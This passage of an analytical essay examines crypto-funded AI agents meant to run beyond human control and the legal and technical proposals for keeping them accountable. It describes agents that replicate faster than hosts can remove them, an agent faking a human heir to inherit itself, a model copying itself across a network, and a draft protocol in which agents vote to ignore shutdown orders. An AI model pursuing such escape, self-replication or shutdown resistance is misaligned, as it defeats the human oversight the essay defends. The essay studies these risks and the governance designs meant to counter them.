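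Buterin replied on 19 February that it was wrong to lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, by which he appears to mean the gap between what an AI does and a human's chance to respond. According to ForkLog, he gave two reasons. Such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people, and once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, such agents would increase the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". He added that Ethereum's purpose was to free people, not to create something that acts on its own while people's situation stays the same or gets worse.

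Two defences of Wen's project appear in a Bankless article by David Christopher. Nader Dabit, a technology executive, argued that crypto has always advanced through experiments, often by people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher noted that an agent that runs all day can cost its user a lot in model calls, so it would help if the agent could cover its own costs. He wanted more experiments like Automaton, but in controlled settings, and suggested that Ethereum developers build a sandbox for them.

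Neither defence requires an agent that humans can't stop. A user can let an agent earn its running costs and still be able to shut it down, and an experimenter usually wants to be able to end the experiment. By supporting controlled settings, Christopher also concedes much of what Buterin said.

Buterin objects mainly to agents acting for long periods without human correction, and less to the lack of liability. A rich, well-known deployer who promised to pay for any damage would satisfy many of the critics discussed above, but wouldn't resolve his objection. An agent's income provides some feedback, but only from people who can withhold payment, and the buyers in the invented fraud have already paid.

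The announcement doesn't show that Automaton was beyond human control, since, as Allen and colleagues argue, a wallet alone doesn't stop people from shutting an agent down.

### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent can also lose its operator without anyone intending it. Two 2026 papers that Hu co-wrote explore what happens when the operator dies. Both use speculative design, which means inventing a future technology in detail to expose its problems. They show how such agents might go wrong but give no evidence of how often they would.

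*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a person who sets up an agent to earn money on a blockchain, holds the keys that control it and collects the profits, then dies or loses the keys. The same thing can happen to an agent owned by a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain, if its members stop voting. Nothing on the blockchain shows the change. The agent keeps trading with nobody checking or correcting it, and its behaviour drifts towards whatever keeps it funded. If it runs out of money it freezes, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending more.

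Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. Owners generally answer for harm their animals do, but nobody answers for harm done by feral ones. States can still cull feral pigs, but Hu and Fangting assume nobody can kill a feral agent.

The paper then invents a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When an owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir does so, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool. The authors worked with language models to find ways of attacking this scheme:

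- Someone bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead and takes the agent.
- Someone hides a death so that they can keep using the dead owner's keys.
- An heir has a financial reason to kill the owner.
- The agent assembles a fake human identity, names it as heir and in effect inherits itself.

Stricter checks make each attack harder, but they bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were meant to do without. The standard would bind only agents whose developers adopted it. Its more modest lesson is that requiring a human owner at launch isn't enough, because the agent may long outlast its owner.

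*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes a hypothetical person who wants this outcome. They write instructions and set aside money while alive, and an agent starts up after their death to carry the instructions out. Hu and his co-author, Iris Long, built a website where people can draft such wills and rehearse them in simulation, though none takes effect. One participant wanted their social media photos maintained and retouched forever. Another, who regretted a past wrong, asked whether an agent that kept repaying people could still count as the person who had set it up.

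Hu and Long ask who would answer for an agent's acts when its author can no longer reconsider them or be punished for them. Lawyers use the term "dead hand" for a related problem, dead people controlling property indefinitely, and the common law limits how long some trusts can control property this way. Human executors also provide a safeguard because they can disobey, whereas an agent that followed its instructions faithfully would not. For example, Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused.

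This case is the hardest for the argument that deployers remain answerable for giving up control, because the harm may come after the author's death, when nobody can question or punish them. The design includes a way to end the agent, such as a joint decision by descendants, a court's certification or a community vote, but the living can use only the method that the author agreed to before dying.

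## The case that these agents can be stopped in practice

Sceptics doubt that the famous agents are beyond anyone's control, though the builders and critics described so far mostly agree that such agents exist or soon will. An agent needs a wallet key, a language model, a machine to run on and accounts with other companies, and sceptics argue that whoever controlled one of these could usually have stopped it.

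Truth Terminal, Freysa, Spore.fun, Automaton and MoltBunker are good tests of this argument because promoters or admirers have described each as wholly or partly beyond human control.

### Truth Terminal

The chatbot Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024, and by October its posts had made a joke token called GOAT famous. According to the Daily Dot, a viral post called Truth Terminal an autonomous AI worth about $150 million and claimed that the investor Marc Andreessen had sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin to help it "escape into the wild".

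The $150 million was the paper value of all GOAT tokens, not the chatbot's own money. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) reports that an unidentified person created the token. Truth Terminal held about 1.93 million tokens, which were worth about $1 million on paper when the price reached $0.52.

Its creator, Andy Ayrey, made it by further training Llama, an open-weight model, on his own conversations with another chatbot. No model company could therefore cut it off by closing an account, but Ayrey chose which posts it replied to and filtered out racist output. People tried to trick Ayrey's chatbot into sending them money, which Lazar considers pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

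Ayrey didn't hide this. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* quotes him as saying that he managed the wallet and that the chatbot wrote all of its own posts. Both statements can be true, since a model can write every word while a person decides what gets published. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Agnew calls him the "human operator".

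The chatbot may not even have created the wallet. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the chatbot invented an address, and Ayrey had to create a real wallet before the money was lost. MDZ's account needs some caution because it claims that the AI earned $66 million and can't spend a cent, but also that it paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator.

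Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that Ayrey later used his control of the money to sell the chatbot's holdings of another joke token privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". CryptoRank, a crypto data site, put the chatbot's portfolio at $43 million, spread over more than 500 tokens, but noted that selling them quickly would destroy most of the projects behind them. CryptoRank's conclusion that humans control the wallets of all AI agents goes too far, because the makers of tee_hee_he described no way for a human to get its Ethereum key.

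Ayrey said he would transfer the wallet to a trust or a similar legal entity, and CryptoRank reports that by early 2025 he had decided to set up a foundation. Either would move the power to spend the money from Ayrey to trustees or directors, whom a court can identify and give orders to. Lazar describes a more ambitious plan, in which the chatbot would have legal authority over its wallet, but doubts that it would persuade the US tax authorities.

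### Freysa

The claim made for Freysa, the agent guarding a pool of prize money, was narrower than the claims for Truth Terminal, because its game invited players to win the money by persuasion. Despite Freysa's rule against paying out, anyone with a good enough argument could take the money, even without a key. That is fine in a game whose players know the rules, but not in an agent that looks after other people's savings. If the agent in the invented fraud worked this way, one of the 500 buyers might persuade it to repay them, but a thief might get to the money first.

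The claim also covered only the money. Freysa still needed a model to read the players' messages and a machine to run the program, so anyone who could withdraw either could stop the game. If only the agent could authorise payments, stopping it this way would leave the prize money stuck.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best documented of the five. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala, which sells enclave computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. Under its rules, only an AI could create another AI, and Phala advertised agents that "evolve without human intervention".

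An agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings if its token reached a total paper value of $500,000. An automatic rule shut down agents that failed to reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, and moved their remaining money to a common treasury.

Hu and Rong (*Spore in the Wild*, 2025) collected 17,214 of the original agent's posts from January to April 2025, examined blockchain records and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. They found that the agents funded themselves and reproduced as designed, but not for long. The second generation had two agents, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

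The rules ended agents whose tokens failed, so the descendants' deaths don't show that anyone could stop an agent that was doing well. But Hu and Rong write that the developers could have ended the surviving agent too, since they had their own kill switch and could use it on any agent "at will". The developers' company, Phala, was also involved in hosting the agents, which ran on its network of enclave machines. X could suspend the accounts the agents used to promote their tokens.

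Yet Hu and Rong later ranked Spore.fun high in *Sovereign Agents*, largely on the premise that its developers have no such power. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, which Hu also co-wrote, cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can step in and stop.

The developers may have removed the switch, or the 2025 study may have used "kill switch" loosely for the automatic rule that ended failing agents. The words "at will" make the second explanation less likely. The 2025 study is also the more direct source, because it is based on interviews with the people who built the system, while the later papers mention Spore.fun only briefly as an example. Until someone documents a change in the design, the safer conclusion is that the developers could stop the agents.

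The developers could also change how agents reproduced. "Snipers", traders who often use bots, bought up new tokens as soon as they went on sale, leaving little for anyone else. The developers hastily wrote a fix that spread the money for a launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one snipers had affected least. A later version launched a series of candidates and announced a token's address only when its early buying looked normal. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much human help are really evolving in the wild.

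Investors had some influence too. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent agent's tokens could vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring, though this gave them no control over the parent's wallet.

### Automaton and MoltBunker

David Christopher's article for Bankless describes Automaton, Sigil Wen's self-funding agent, as an open-source template, which means anyone can launch a copy. Each copy can buy its servers and model calls from one supplier, Conway Cloud.

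If Conway refused to serve an agent, the agent would lose its machine and its model at once, even though Conway requires no account that could be suspended. The agent pays for both in a stablecoin, so the issuer could also leave the agent unable to pay for either by freezing its funds.

The design Christopher describes does not hide the wallet key from the person who launches the agent. So even if Automaton funds itself, its deployer might still be able to take its money. When Christopher wrote in February 2026, nobody had verified that Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

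The promoters of MoltBunker, which appeared in January 2026, advertised it as a network where AI agents could run and copy themselves with no central gatekeepers and no kill switch. Observers have questioned the project's credibility. Advertising can't show who would own the machines, hold the keys or supply the models, so MoltBunker is evidence that someone wanted to offer unstoppable hosting, but not that anyone has done so.

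### Who held which power

The table applies the four powers to the five projects. "Probably" means that nobody has reported using the power, and the conclusion is based on how the system worked.

| Project | Halt | Alter | Seize assets | Hold someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey; X could also suspend its account | Ayrey, who trained the model and filtered its posts | Ayrey, who managed the wallet | Ayrey, and any trust or foundation that takes over |
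| Freysa | Probably whoever supplied the machine or model | Players could change its decisions by persuasion | Any player who persuaded it to pay | Probably the game's organisers |
| Spore.fun | The developers, according to the 2025 study; later papers deny it | The developers changed how agents launched tokens, and token holders voted on offspring | Unclear; a failed agent's money went to a common treasury | Tong and Phala for the launch; unclear for later generations |
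| Automaton | Probably the person who launched the copy, or Conway Cloud | Probably the person who launched the copy | Probably the person who launched the copy; the issuer could freeze its stablecoins | The person who launched the copy, if anyone can identify them |
| MoltBunker | Nobody, according to its promoters; unverified | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Truth Terminal had an operator by any definition. The evidence on Spore.fun suggests that someone could halt its agents too, though it doesn't clearly show that anyone could seize their money. If ending an agent by hand sent its money to the common treasury, as the automatic rule did, whoever controlled the treasury could have gained from ending a successful agent. That would have given the developers considerable power over agents they described as independent.

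The enclave experiment tee_hee_he comes closest to a counterexample. Its makers gave up the account for a week, but they could still have turned off the machine.

This record is biased in the sceptics' favour, because the projects people have studied are mostly ones whose makers wanted publicity, gave interviews or put their names to the work. Someone running a fraud through an irrevocable agent would have good reasons to avoid all of these, and outsiders might mistake the agent for an ordinary bot or a human fraudster. So although the table is good evidence about the famous agents, it is weak evidence that no irrevocable agent exists.

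### Dependencies that builders can remove

Builders can reply that only early versions have these weaknesses. Truth Terminal needed Ayrey because he put himself between the model and the account. Within months, tee_hee_he showed that a program could take over an account and shut its makers out. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points out that an agent can already buy model calls without a human's account.

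Money is also less of an obstacle to these agents than it seems. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a model that its maker says costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running all week at that rate would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. If the surviving Spore.fun agent could turn its $114,072 into cash, it could pay $1 an hour for 13 years.

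Earning a steady income is harder for an agent. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of complete freelance projects, and they note that small errors accumulate over long tasks. The test used agents available by early 2026, so it is weak evidence of how long this obstacle will last. An agent also doesn't have to do good work if it commits fraud, as in the invented case where one took in $600,000 by lying about a business.

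Qu and colleagues expect replication to remove an agent's dependence on a single machine. Suppose hosts remove three copies a day and the agent starts four. The agent gains a copy each day, even though every host has a working off switch and uses it. If the hosts remove five a day, the agent eventually disappears. Stopping it would then depend on how quickly all the hosts together remove copies, rather than on whether somebody can turn off a given machine.

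No agent in the table has passed that test. Spore.fun came closest because its agents reproduced, but the offspring all died even though nobody was trying to shut them down. Each copy also has to pay for itself. Four copies at $1 an hour each would cost $96 a day, far more than the blogging agent earned.

Developers' interests may delay fully independent agents. Qu and colleagues compare agents whose offspring each have a private wallet with agents that share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. People who build agents for profit therefore have a reason to keep some control, though people who build them out of conviction may not.

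An agent's dependence on its audience is the hardest to remove. X can limit how often an agent posts or suspend its account, even if the agent runs in an enclave. An agent can move to another service, but it can't take its followers, and a Spore.fun agent needed followers to sell its token. Hu and Rong conclude in *Spore in the Wild* that self-sovereignty will remain provisional until the platforms and other services that agents rely on are decentralised too.

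### Powers that nobody has to use

Someone who can stop an agent protects other people only if they notice the harm and are willing to act. Ayrey could filter Truth Terminal's posts, and he removed racist ones but allowed sexual ones. He may have chosen well, but because the choice was his, people harmed by a post could not have relied on him to block it.

Spore.fun's developers had more power, but the interventions described in *Spore in the Wild* were meant to help the agents survive and keep the experiment going, which isn't the same as protecting the people who bought the tokens. The first fix for snipers made things worse for ordinary buyers, who complained that it amounted to a swindle announced in advance. The developers may also have had mixed motives, because their company sold the computing that the agents paid for.

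Stopping an agent also depends on acting in time. A Spore.fun agent could go from issuing a token to producing offspring or dying within hours. A developer who checks on the agents once a day could have a working kill switch and still find that buyers had lost their money before anyone thought to use it.

The host in the hypothetical fraud has even less reason to act. It earns part of the $50 a day that the agent spends on hosting and model calls, and its rental contract gives it no obligations to the 500 buyers. If one buyer complains, the host may wait for proof, or for a court order that takes months. The agent could keep taking money from new buyers during that wait, even though the sceptics would be right that it can be stopped.

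## The case for requiring a responsible person behind every agent

The host of the fraudulent agent can keep collecting its fee because no rule requires it to know whose agent it is hosting. Several lawyers and computer scientists argue that an identified person or company should have to answer for an agent's actions before the agent can rent computing power, open an account or sell anything. Under such a rule, the 500 buyers could identify someone to sue.

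The law already requires registration of a company before it trades, a car before it goes on a public road and a ship before it sails abroad. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of registration as making sure that when harm occurs, the law already has an identified person to attribute it to. Registration doesn't stop companies, drivers or shipowners from doing harm.

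Blycha and colleagues see accountability for agents failing in two ways. Sometimes the deployer is known but denies responsibility for conduct they neither directed nor foresaw. In other cases the agent has no owner, so there is nobody to sue. Compulsory registration is meant to keep ownerless agents out. When a known deployer denies responsibility, registration provides only evidence, a dated record of what the agent had permission to do. Blycha and colleagues concede that this record doesn't settle what a reasonable person in the deployer's position would have foreseen.

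The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that rules that base liability on control create an incentive to give up control. Requiring a registered owner would also remove that incentive, because the owner would remain answerable after giving up control.

### Ways of tying an agent to a person

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has proposed registering agents, each with a named owner. A register helps victims only if they can tell which entry belongs to the agent that harmed them. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors consider identifiers that show when an agent has taken part in an activity, along with real-time monitoring and logs. An identifier works like a car's number plate. A witness can note down the plate without knowing the driver, but it can be traced to an owner only because an authority keeps a list.

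A deployer could avoid both registration and identifiers by ignoring them. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has argued for limits on agents that no one can trace to an owner. One obvious limit is to make an agent's permission to operate expire unless a known person renews it.

*Agents, Inc.* (2026), by the legal studies professor Kevin Werbach, borrows from company law to give deployers a reason to register their agents voluntarily, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it. Basic registration gives an agent a unique number. Standard registration records what the agent is for, who is responsible for it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is, and the deployer gets legal protections in return. For full registration, the deployer also posts a bond (money set aside to pay claims) and accepts a procedure for settling disputes.

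Other proposals rely on credentials, signed digital statements that anyone can check. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) use one to bind an agent, for a limited time, to the human who delegated a task to it. The owner might, for instance, sign a credential that lets the agent spend up to $1,000 by Friday. A shop can then check the signature, the amount and the date before it accepts an order. The proposal also addresses the threat that an owner will deny responsibility for the agent. Denial would be harder because only the owner's key could have made the signature.

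Ramil and colleagues propose that each agent derive its own identifier from a key pair, much as it can get a blockchain address, instead of receiving one from a central office. People copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that distrust one another and share no registrar, and self-made identifiers can keep up with this. But a court also needs to know who is responsible for the agent. The human delegator may also use a self-made identifier, which can prove that the same key signed two statements but doesn't supply a name, so somebody still has to check the person's identity against a document such as a passport.

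*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global register of agents that participants, rather than a state, would govern through blockchain organisations, with closer supervision for riskier agents. It also proposes special legal entities for AI, to manage limited liability, and compulsory insurance, so that money is available for claims. People with the least risky agents would certify themselves, so much would depend on whether they described those agents honestly.

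### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues published the most detailed of these designs in November 2026. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, starts with an independent register. Each entry ties an agent to an identified person or company and contains a fingerprint of the agent's identity and state, so that nobody can quietly swap in another program. The registrar rejects agents whose ownership is ambiguous, so an agent set up to act on its own behalf can't register.

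The responsible person signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, both in ordinary language and in a form software can apply. Before each act the mandate covers, a program attached to the agent checks the act against the mandate. The program can allow the act, refuse it, ask a named human, or refer the question to the service that keeps the agent's full legal record. When the agent deals with another business, it presents a credential stating its authority, and the business checks this credential against the register's signed records.

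In the paper's sample exchange, an agent with authority to spend up to A$50,000 on data licences asks to make a A$12,000 purchase. The seller's software confirms that the agent has an entry and that the purchase is within the agent's limit, finds no revocation, and allows the sale.

The credential expires on a set date, and the mandate can also require the agent to check in. In one example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must ask for instructions five times in every 24 hours, and it buys no tickets if nobody answers. If an agent misses too many check-ins, it loses its authority, and every business that checks its authority will refuse to deal with it.

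These rules suit an agent whose owner has died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an agent that keeps trading after its owner's death, and uses heirs, witnesses and votes to find it a new owner. Under AULA, the agent's calls would go unanswered or its credential would expire. But the call-home duty works only if a person answers, and a script the owner left running could keep answering five times a day.

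The responsible person, or a court or other authority with power over them, can also revoke the agent's authority early. Revocation cancels the credentials of any sub-agents too. The program attached to the agent then blocks further acts, and if the agent has got free of that program, businesses that check credentials still turn it away. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal kill switch", though an agent that has got free may keep running. A business that hasn't heard about the revocation can also go on accepting the credential until it expires. The agent presented the sample credential on 11 September 2026, and it was valid until the end of the year. If no shorter limit applied, such a business could go on accepting it for 111 days after that date.

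Requiring a credential makes it possible to withdraw an irrevocable agent's authority without getting inside the enclave. A known deployer could perhaps register an agent they had sealed, but the mandate has to state how someone may suspend, change or retire it. The power to withdraw the credential, like an off switch, is compatible with protecting depositors from theft but not with resisting censorship.

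Suppose the deployer in the invented fraud had registered under their real name. The buyers could look up the agent but not its owner, because the public record contains no names. Local law would require the registrar to disclose the name, and a court could then order the deployer to repay the $600,000. Once the agent lost its authority, its host and model company would refuse to serve it if they took part in the registration scheme. None of this would release the money in the agent's wallet or stop the smart contract from selling tokens.

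Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Simulations were running at a supercomputing centre when the paper appeared, but there were no results yet. The paper also leaves for later a formal specification, an account of the attacks the design must withstand and the detailed format of the credential exchange. It discloses that two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications on the architecture, and it invites governments to discuss the design in commercial confidence. The lack of evidence and the commercial interest are both reasons for caution about the paper's larger claim that legal and economic systems need infrastructure of this kind to keep functioning alongside autonomous machines.

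### Aylward's Internet-Draft

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes much more frequent checks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard. It has a single author and a stated expiry date of 30 July 2026, and according to its notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

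Under the draft, an operator would apply to a regional authority, describe the agent's purpose and assess its risks. The authority would test the agent, place it in one of five risk tiers and issue a certificate. A part of the software that the agent can't alter would report to the authority at fixed intervals and receive a short-lived token each time. Without a current token, the agent would lose its trusted status. A coding assistant would report every hour and a trading bot every five minutes. The trading bot could work for one hour without contact, but chatbots and coding assistants could do so indefinitely. A deployer who passed off a fraudulent agent as a simple chatbot would therefore escape most of the supervision.

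The authority could shut an agent down, and the agent couldn't restart without the authority's permission. Every 15 minutes the authority would also publish a list of agents that had broken the rules, and cloud companies and internet providers would refuse to serve them. Operators could appeal to an independent board.

Although Aylward's protocol has a compulsory kill switch, it would also let agents in the two highest tiers vote against an order. If, say, more than 75% of a group rejected a shutdown command as abnormal, perhaps because it would close a hospital, the group would ignore the command, limit itself to safe operations and alert human reviewers. This protects the hospital if someone hijacks the authority, but it leaves agents to judge which shutdown orders are genuine.

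### What governments required by late 2026

Blycha and colleagues find that no digital identity scheme in force covers AI agents. The existing rules closest to a registration requirement apply mainly to government bodies or to a limited class of AI systems.

| Government | Who must register or be named | Force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of certain high-risk AI systems register themselves and the system | Binding once the high-risk rules take effect; registration must come before sale or use |
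| Australia | Federal agencies name officials accountable for AI | Mandatory for agencies; guidance for businesses is voluntary |
| New South Wales | Each state agency names an accountable official and registers every use of AI | Mandatory; first annual attestation due on 31 October 2027 |
| Canada | Federal institutions must have a human make the final decision in high-impact cases | Mandatory for those institutions |
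| Singapore | Organisations should make humans accountable for their agents | Voluntary |
| United States | Nobody; a June 2026 order tells federal prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully | Existing criminal law |
| Vietnam | Software could have an electronic identity that leads to its owner or lawful manager | Draft law, before the National Assembly in October 2026 |

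The EU's register comes closest to a general register for private companies. It even covers systems that their providers have judged not to be high-risk. But it records only that a system exists and who provides it, and doesn't track what the system does. Most agents also probably fall outside the listed categories. The agent in the invented fraud, which sells tokens on social media, probably would too.

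Several governments were considering identities for agents themselves. Singapore was exploring whether it could adapt the internet's domain name system to track agents, and whether it needed a national registry. Estonia was testing identity codes for AI. In Australia, guidance from June 2026 asks federal agencies to give each of their agents a unique identity, and a parliamentary committee has recommended a register of the country's AI companies, though not of their agents. The US standards institute, NIST, had begun work on how agents could prove their identity and authority.

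American authorities can already act when they know whom to pursue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. It alleges that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. California didn't need a register of agents to find OpenAI. A duty to register would add most for small, distant or anonymous deployers, who are also the most likely to ignore it.

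### Whether refusal can reach those who don't register

Blycha and colleagues write that the reduction in harm is proportional to the share of agents that are registered. That would be true only if registered and unregistered agents were equally harmful. An honest company will register its customer service agent, but someone who deploys an agent to commit fraud will not. Suppose 950 of 1,000 agents are registered, and ten of the 1,000 are used for fraud. If all ten are among the 50 unregistered agents, registration identifies none of their owners.

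Supporters reply that an unregistered agent still depends on suppliers, and each of them can refuse an agent that has no valid credential. An organisation can adopt this rule on its own without waiting for a law, just as it can decline an unidentified customer. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. If the supporters are right, it matters less how many agents register than what share of suppliers refuse those without credentials.

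But that share has to be very high. If 99 of 100 hosts refuse unregistered agents, the agent can rent from the remaining one, perhaps at a higher price, unless that host faces a penalty. The requirement's effect therefore depends largely on which suppliers an agent can't replace.

Refusal also fails when a supplier doesn't recognise its customer as an agent. Ramil and colleagues observe that current identity systems can't verifiably distinguish AI agents from humans. The fraudulent agent logs in to its social media account with a password, as a person would. To keep it out, the platform would have to ask every user to prove they are human or a registered agent.

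An agent that steals computing power never has to deal with a host. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran an experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test is evidence that the model could copy itself, but not that it could defeat real defences. Blycha and colleagues cite the experiment and acknowledge that AULA would not prevent such a break-in. They expect the copies to be refused when they try to buy something or sell their work.

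That depends on who the customers are. People like the 500 buyers, who believed false claims about a business, are unlikely to ask for the seller's credential, so their wallet software would have to check it for them.

### What a universal requirement would cost

If suppliers refused every agent without a registered owner, honest people would lose some privacy. AULA's public record leaves out names, prices and the text of contracts, and people can search it by agent but not by owner. But the registrar knows who is behind every agent and discloses this as local law provides. The limits on the public record protect a business from curious competitors, but they do little for a dissident whose government can demand the name.

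Open-source developers publish code that strangers run, so it matters a lot whether the duty falls on the author or on the person who launches a copy. An author who had to answer for every copy might stop publishing. AULA's rules would seem to make each person who launched an Automaton answerable for it, rather than Sigil Wen, who published the template. But the requirement would also make running one's own agent more work. Under Aylward's draft, a hobbyist with a trading bot would need certified hardware or an enclave, a risk assessment and tests by the authority. AULA requires a new registration whenever an agent creates another agent, and the delay its checks add has yet to be measured. Large companies could spread these costs over thousands of agents.

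A deployer who wants to stay hidden can pay someone else to sign. The registrar would then see the genuine passport of someone who knows nothing about the agent. If that person has no money, the 500 buyers could win their case and collect nothing. AULA also accepts companies as responsible persons, and a company can be an empty shell. The registrar can refuse anyone whose earlier agents have had their authority revoked, but the deployer can pay another person to sign.

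Money set aside in advance would help more. When the person who signed can't pay victims, the money could come from Werbach's bond, the compulsory insurance that Chaffer and colleagues propose, or the collateral that Ramil and colleagues would tie to an agent's actions. But a $50,000 bond would give each of the 500 buyers only $100 of the $1,200 each had lost, and a bond large enough to repay all $600,000 would keep many honest people from running an agent.

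The registrar would gain a great deal of power, because any agent it refused to register would be shut out of every business that checks. Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of all companies that make or deploy agents, but they haven't settled whether it must also be independent of the services that keep agents' full legal records and can cut off an agent's authority. They also propose signing and linking the entries, so that anyone holding an earlier signed copy could detect a change. But outside tests can't show that a registrar is publishing every record it holds.

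Self-made identifiers and registers run by their participants would avoid a single gatekeeper. But a court needs a verified name, and whoever verifies names can refuse to verify someone. Blycha and colleagues suggest building on national identity schemes, such as Singapore's Singpass and India's Aadhaar. Governments would not need a new system for checking people's identities, but a government that already controls its citizens' official identities could also decide whose agents may do business.

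## The case for holding the agent itself answerable

A register of responsible people doesn't help the victims of an agent whose owner has died, given a false name or never registered it. Some researchers and legal scholars therefore argue that when nobody can find a human to sue, the law should act against the agent itself or whatever it owns.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the most developed version of this argument in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Their example is an AI system that supports itself and outlives its owner, like the agents in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. If it then harms someone, a court may find no responsible person.

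Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a human sponsor would be enough, because sponsors can deny responsibility, die or hide behind anonymous companies. They also don't expect every ownerless agent to be a criminal's tool. People might come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, for example, and keep using it after its owner is gone. If the AI or its environment then changed, a useful service could become harmful with nobody in charge of it.

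### Personhood as a bundle

Companies are the most familiar legal persons that aren't human. Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and some owed to it. In their view, communities confer this status because it solves a problem, and they can confer part of the bundle without the rest. The idea comes from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that the rights of ownership can be held separately. Someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. A court could likewise punish an AI that has no right to vote, without deciding whether it is conscious.

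Leibo and colleagues illustrate the two sides of the bundle with a ship and a river. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law allows an action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing in place of its owner. Officials arrest the ship, and if the owner doesn't come to court and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care, so its status mainly protects it.

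An ownerless agent that does harm would have duties, as a ship does, without the legal protections given to a river. People could therefore sue an AI without having to give it human rights. But it may be politically hard to impose duties on AIs while denying them rights. Leibo and colleagues expect people's attachment to AI companions to create pressure for rights, as it might in a family that spent decades consulting an AI trained on a dead relative's diaries.

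### What it would mean to arrest an agent

Arresting a ship works because ships have several features that the agent in the hypothetical fraud mostly lacks. The agent runs in an enclave and holds $400,000 in a stablecoin and $100,000 in ether.

| What makes it possible to arrest a ship | The agent in the invented fraud |
|---|---|
| It is in one place and has to enter a port | Its machine is somewhere, but the buyers may not know where, and copies could run in several countries |
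| Officials can take control of it | The host can cut the power, but nobody can make the sealed program sign a payment |
| Someone will buy it | A buyer would get a program that takes no orders |
| Its cargo can also pay the claim | The issuer can freeze the stablecoin, but only the agent's key can move the ether |
| It has a name that is hard to shed | It has a wallet address, and it can create another at no cost |
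| Its owner wants it back | Its deployer can't get the money either, and has good reason to stay away |

The last row matters because arresting a ship puts pressure on its absent owner, who may come forward and pay to avoid losing a valuable ship. With an ownerless agent there is nobody to pressure, so the victims depend entirely on what the court can seize and sell.

Cutting the agent's power is the closest equivalent to holding a ship in port. It would stop the false advertising but could leave no one able to move the ether. The court has a better chance of recovering the stablecoin, and it doesn't have to arrest the agent to do so. It can order the issuer, an ordinary company, to freeze the $400,000 and, if the token's contract allows confiscation, hand it over.

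An action in rem against the wallet would still help the buyers in one respect, by letting a court divide the stablecoin among all 500 of them without first identifying the deployer.

A developer could also design an agent that courts can arrest. The sealed program might, for example, pay out when it received an order signed with a court's key. The ship analogy would then fit quite well, but the agent would no longer be irrevocable, because the court could take its assets. The legal remedy works best on agents whose developers have given courts this kind of access.

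### Penalties for something that can copy itself

Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent might need a registered title before it could do business. A court could then seize the title, which represents the agent's right to operate, as well as the agent's program or money. They compare an agent that loses its title to a medieval outlaw, whom a court had stripped of the law's protection. Other agents would have to refuse to serve the agent or risk penalties, and the rules might let anyone take its assets without being liable.

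Like the proposals for compulsory registration, this scheme needs a register and suppliers that refuse to serve unregistered agents, and a court cannot cancel the title of an agent that never registered. Legal status adds most when an agent registered while it had an owner but no longer has one. A court could then name the agent as the defendant, take any money deposited in its name and cancel its title, without first looking for the owner's heirs.

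The scheme would also make companies that train language models check an agent's credentials. Leibo and colleagues consider this practical because only a few identifiable companies can afford to train the underlying models. But these checks would miss an agent that runs on an open-weight model.

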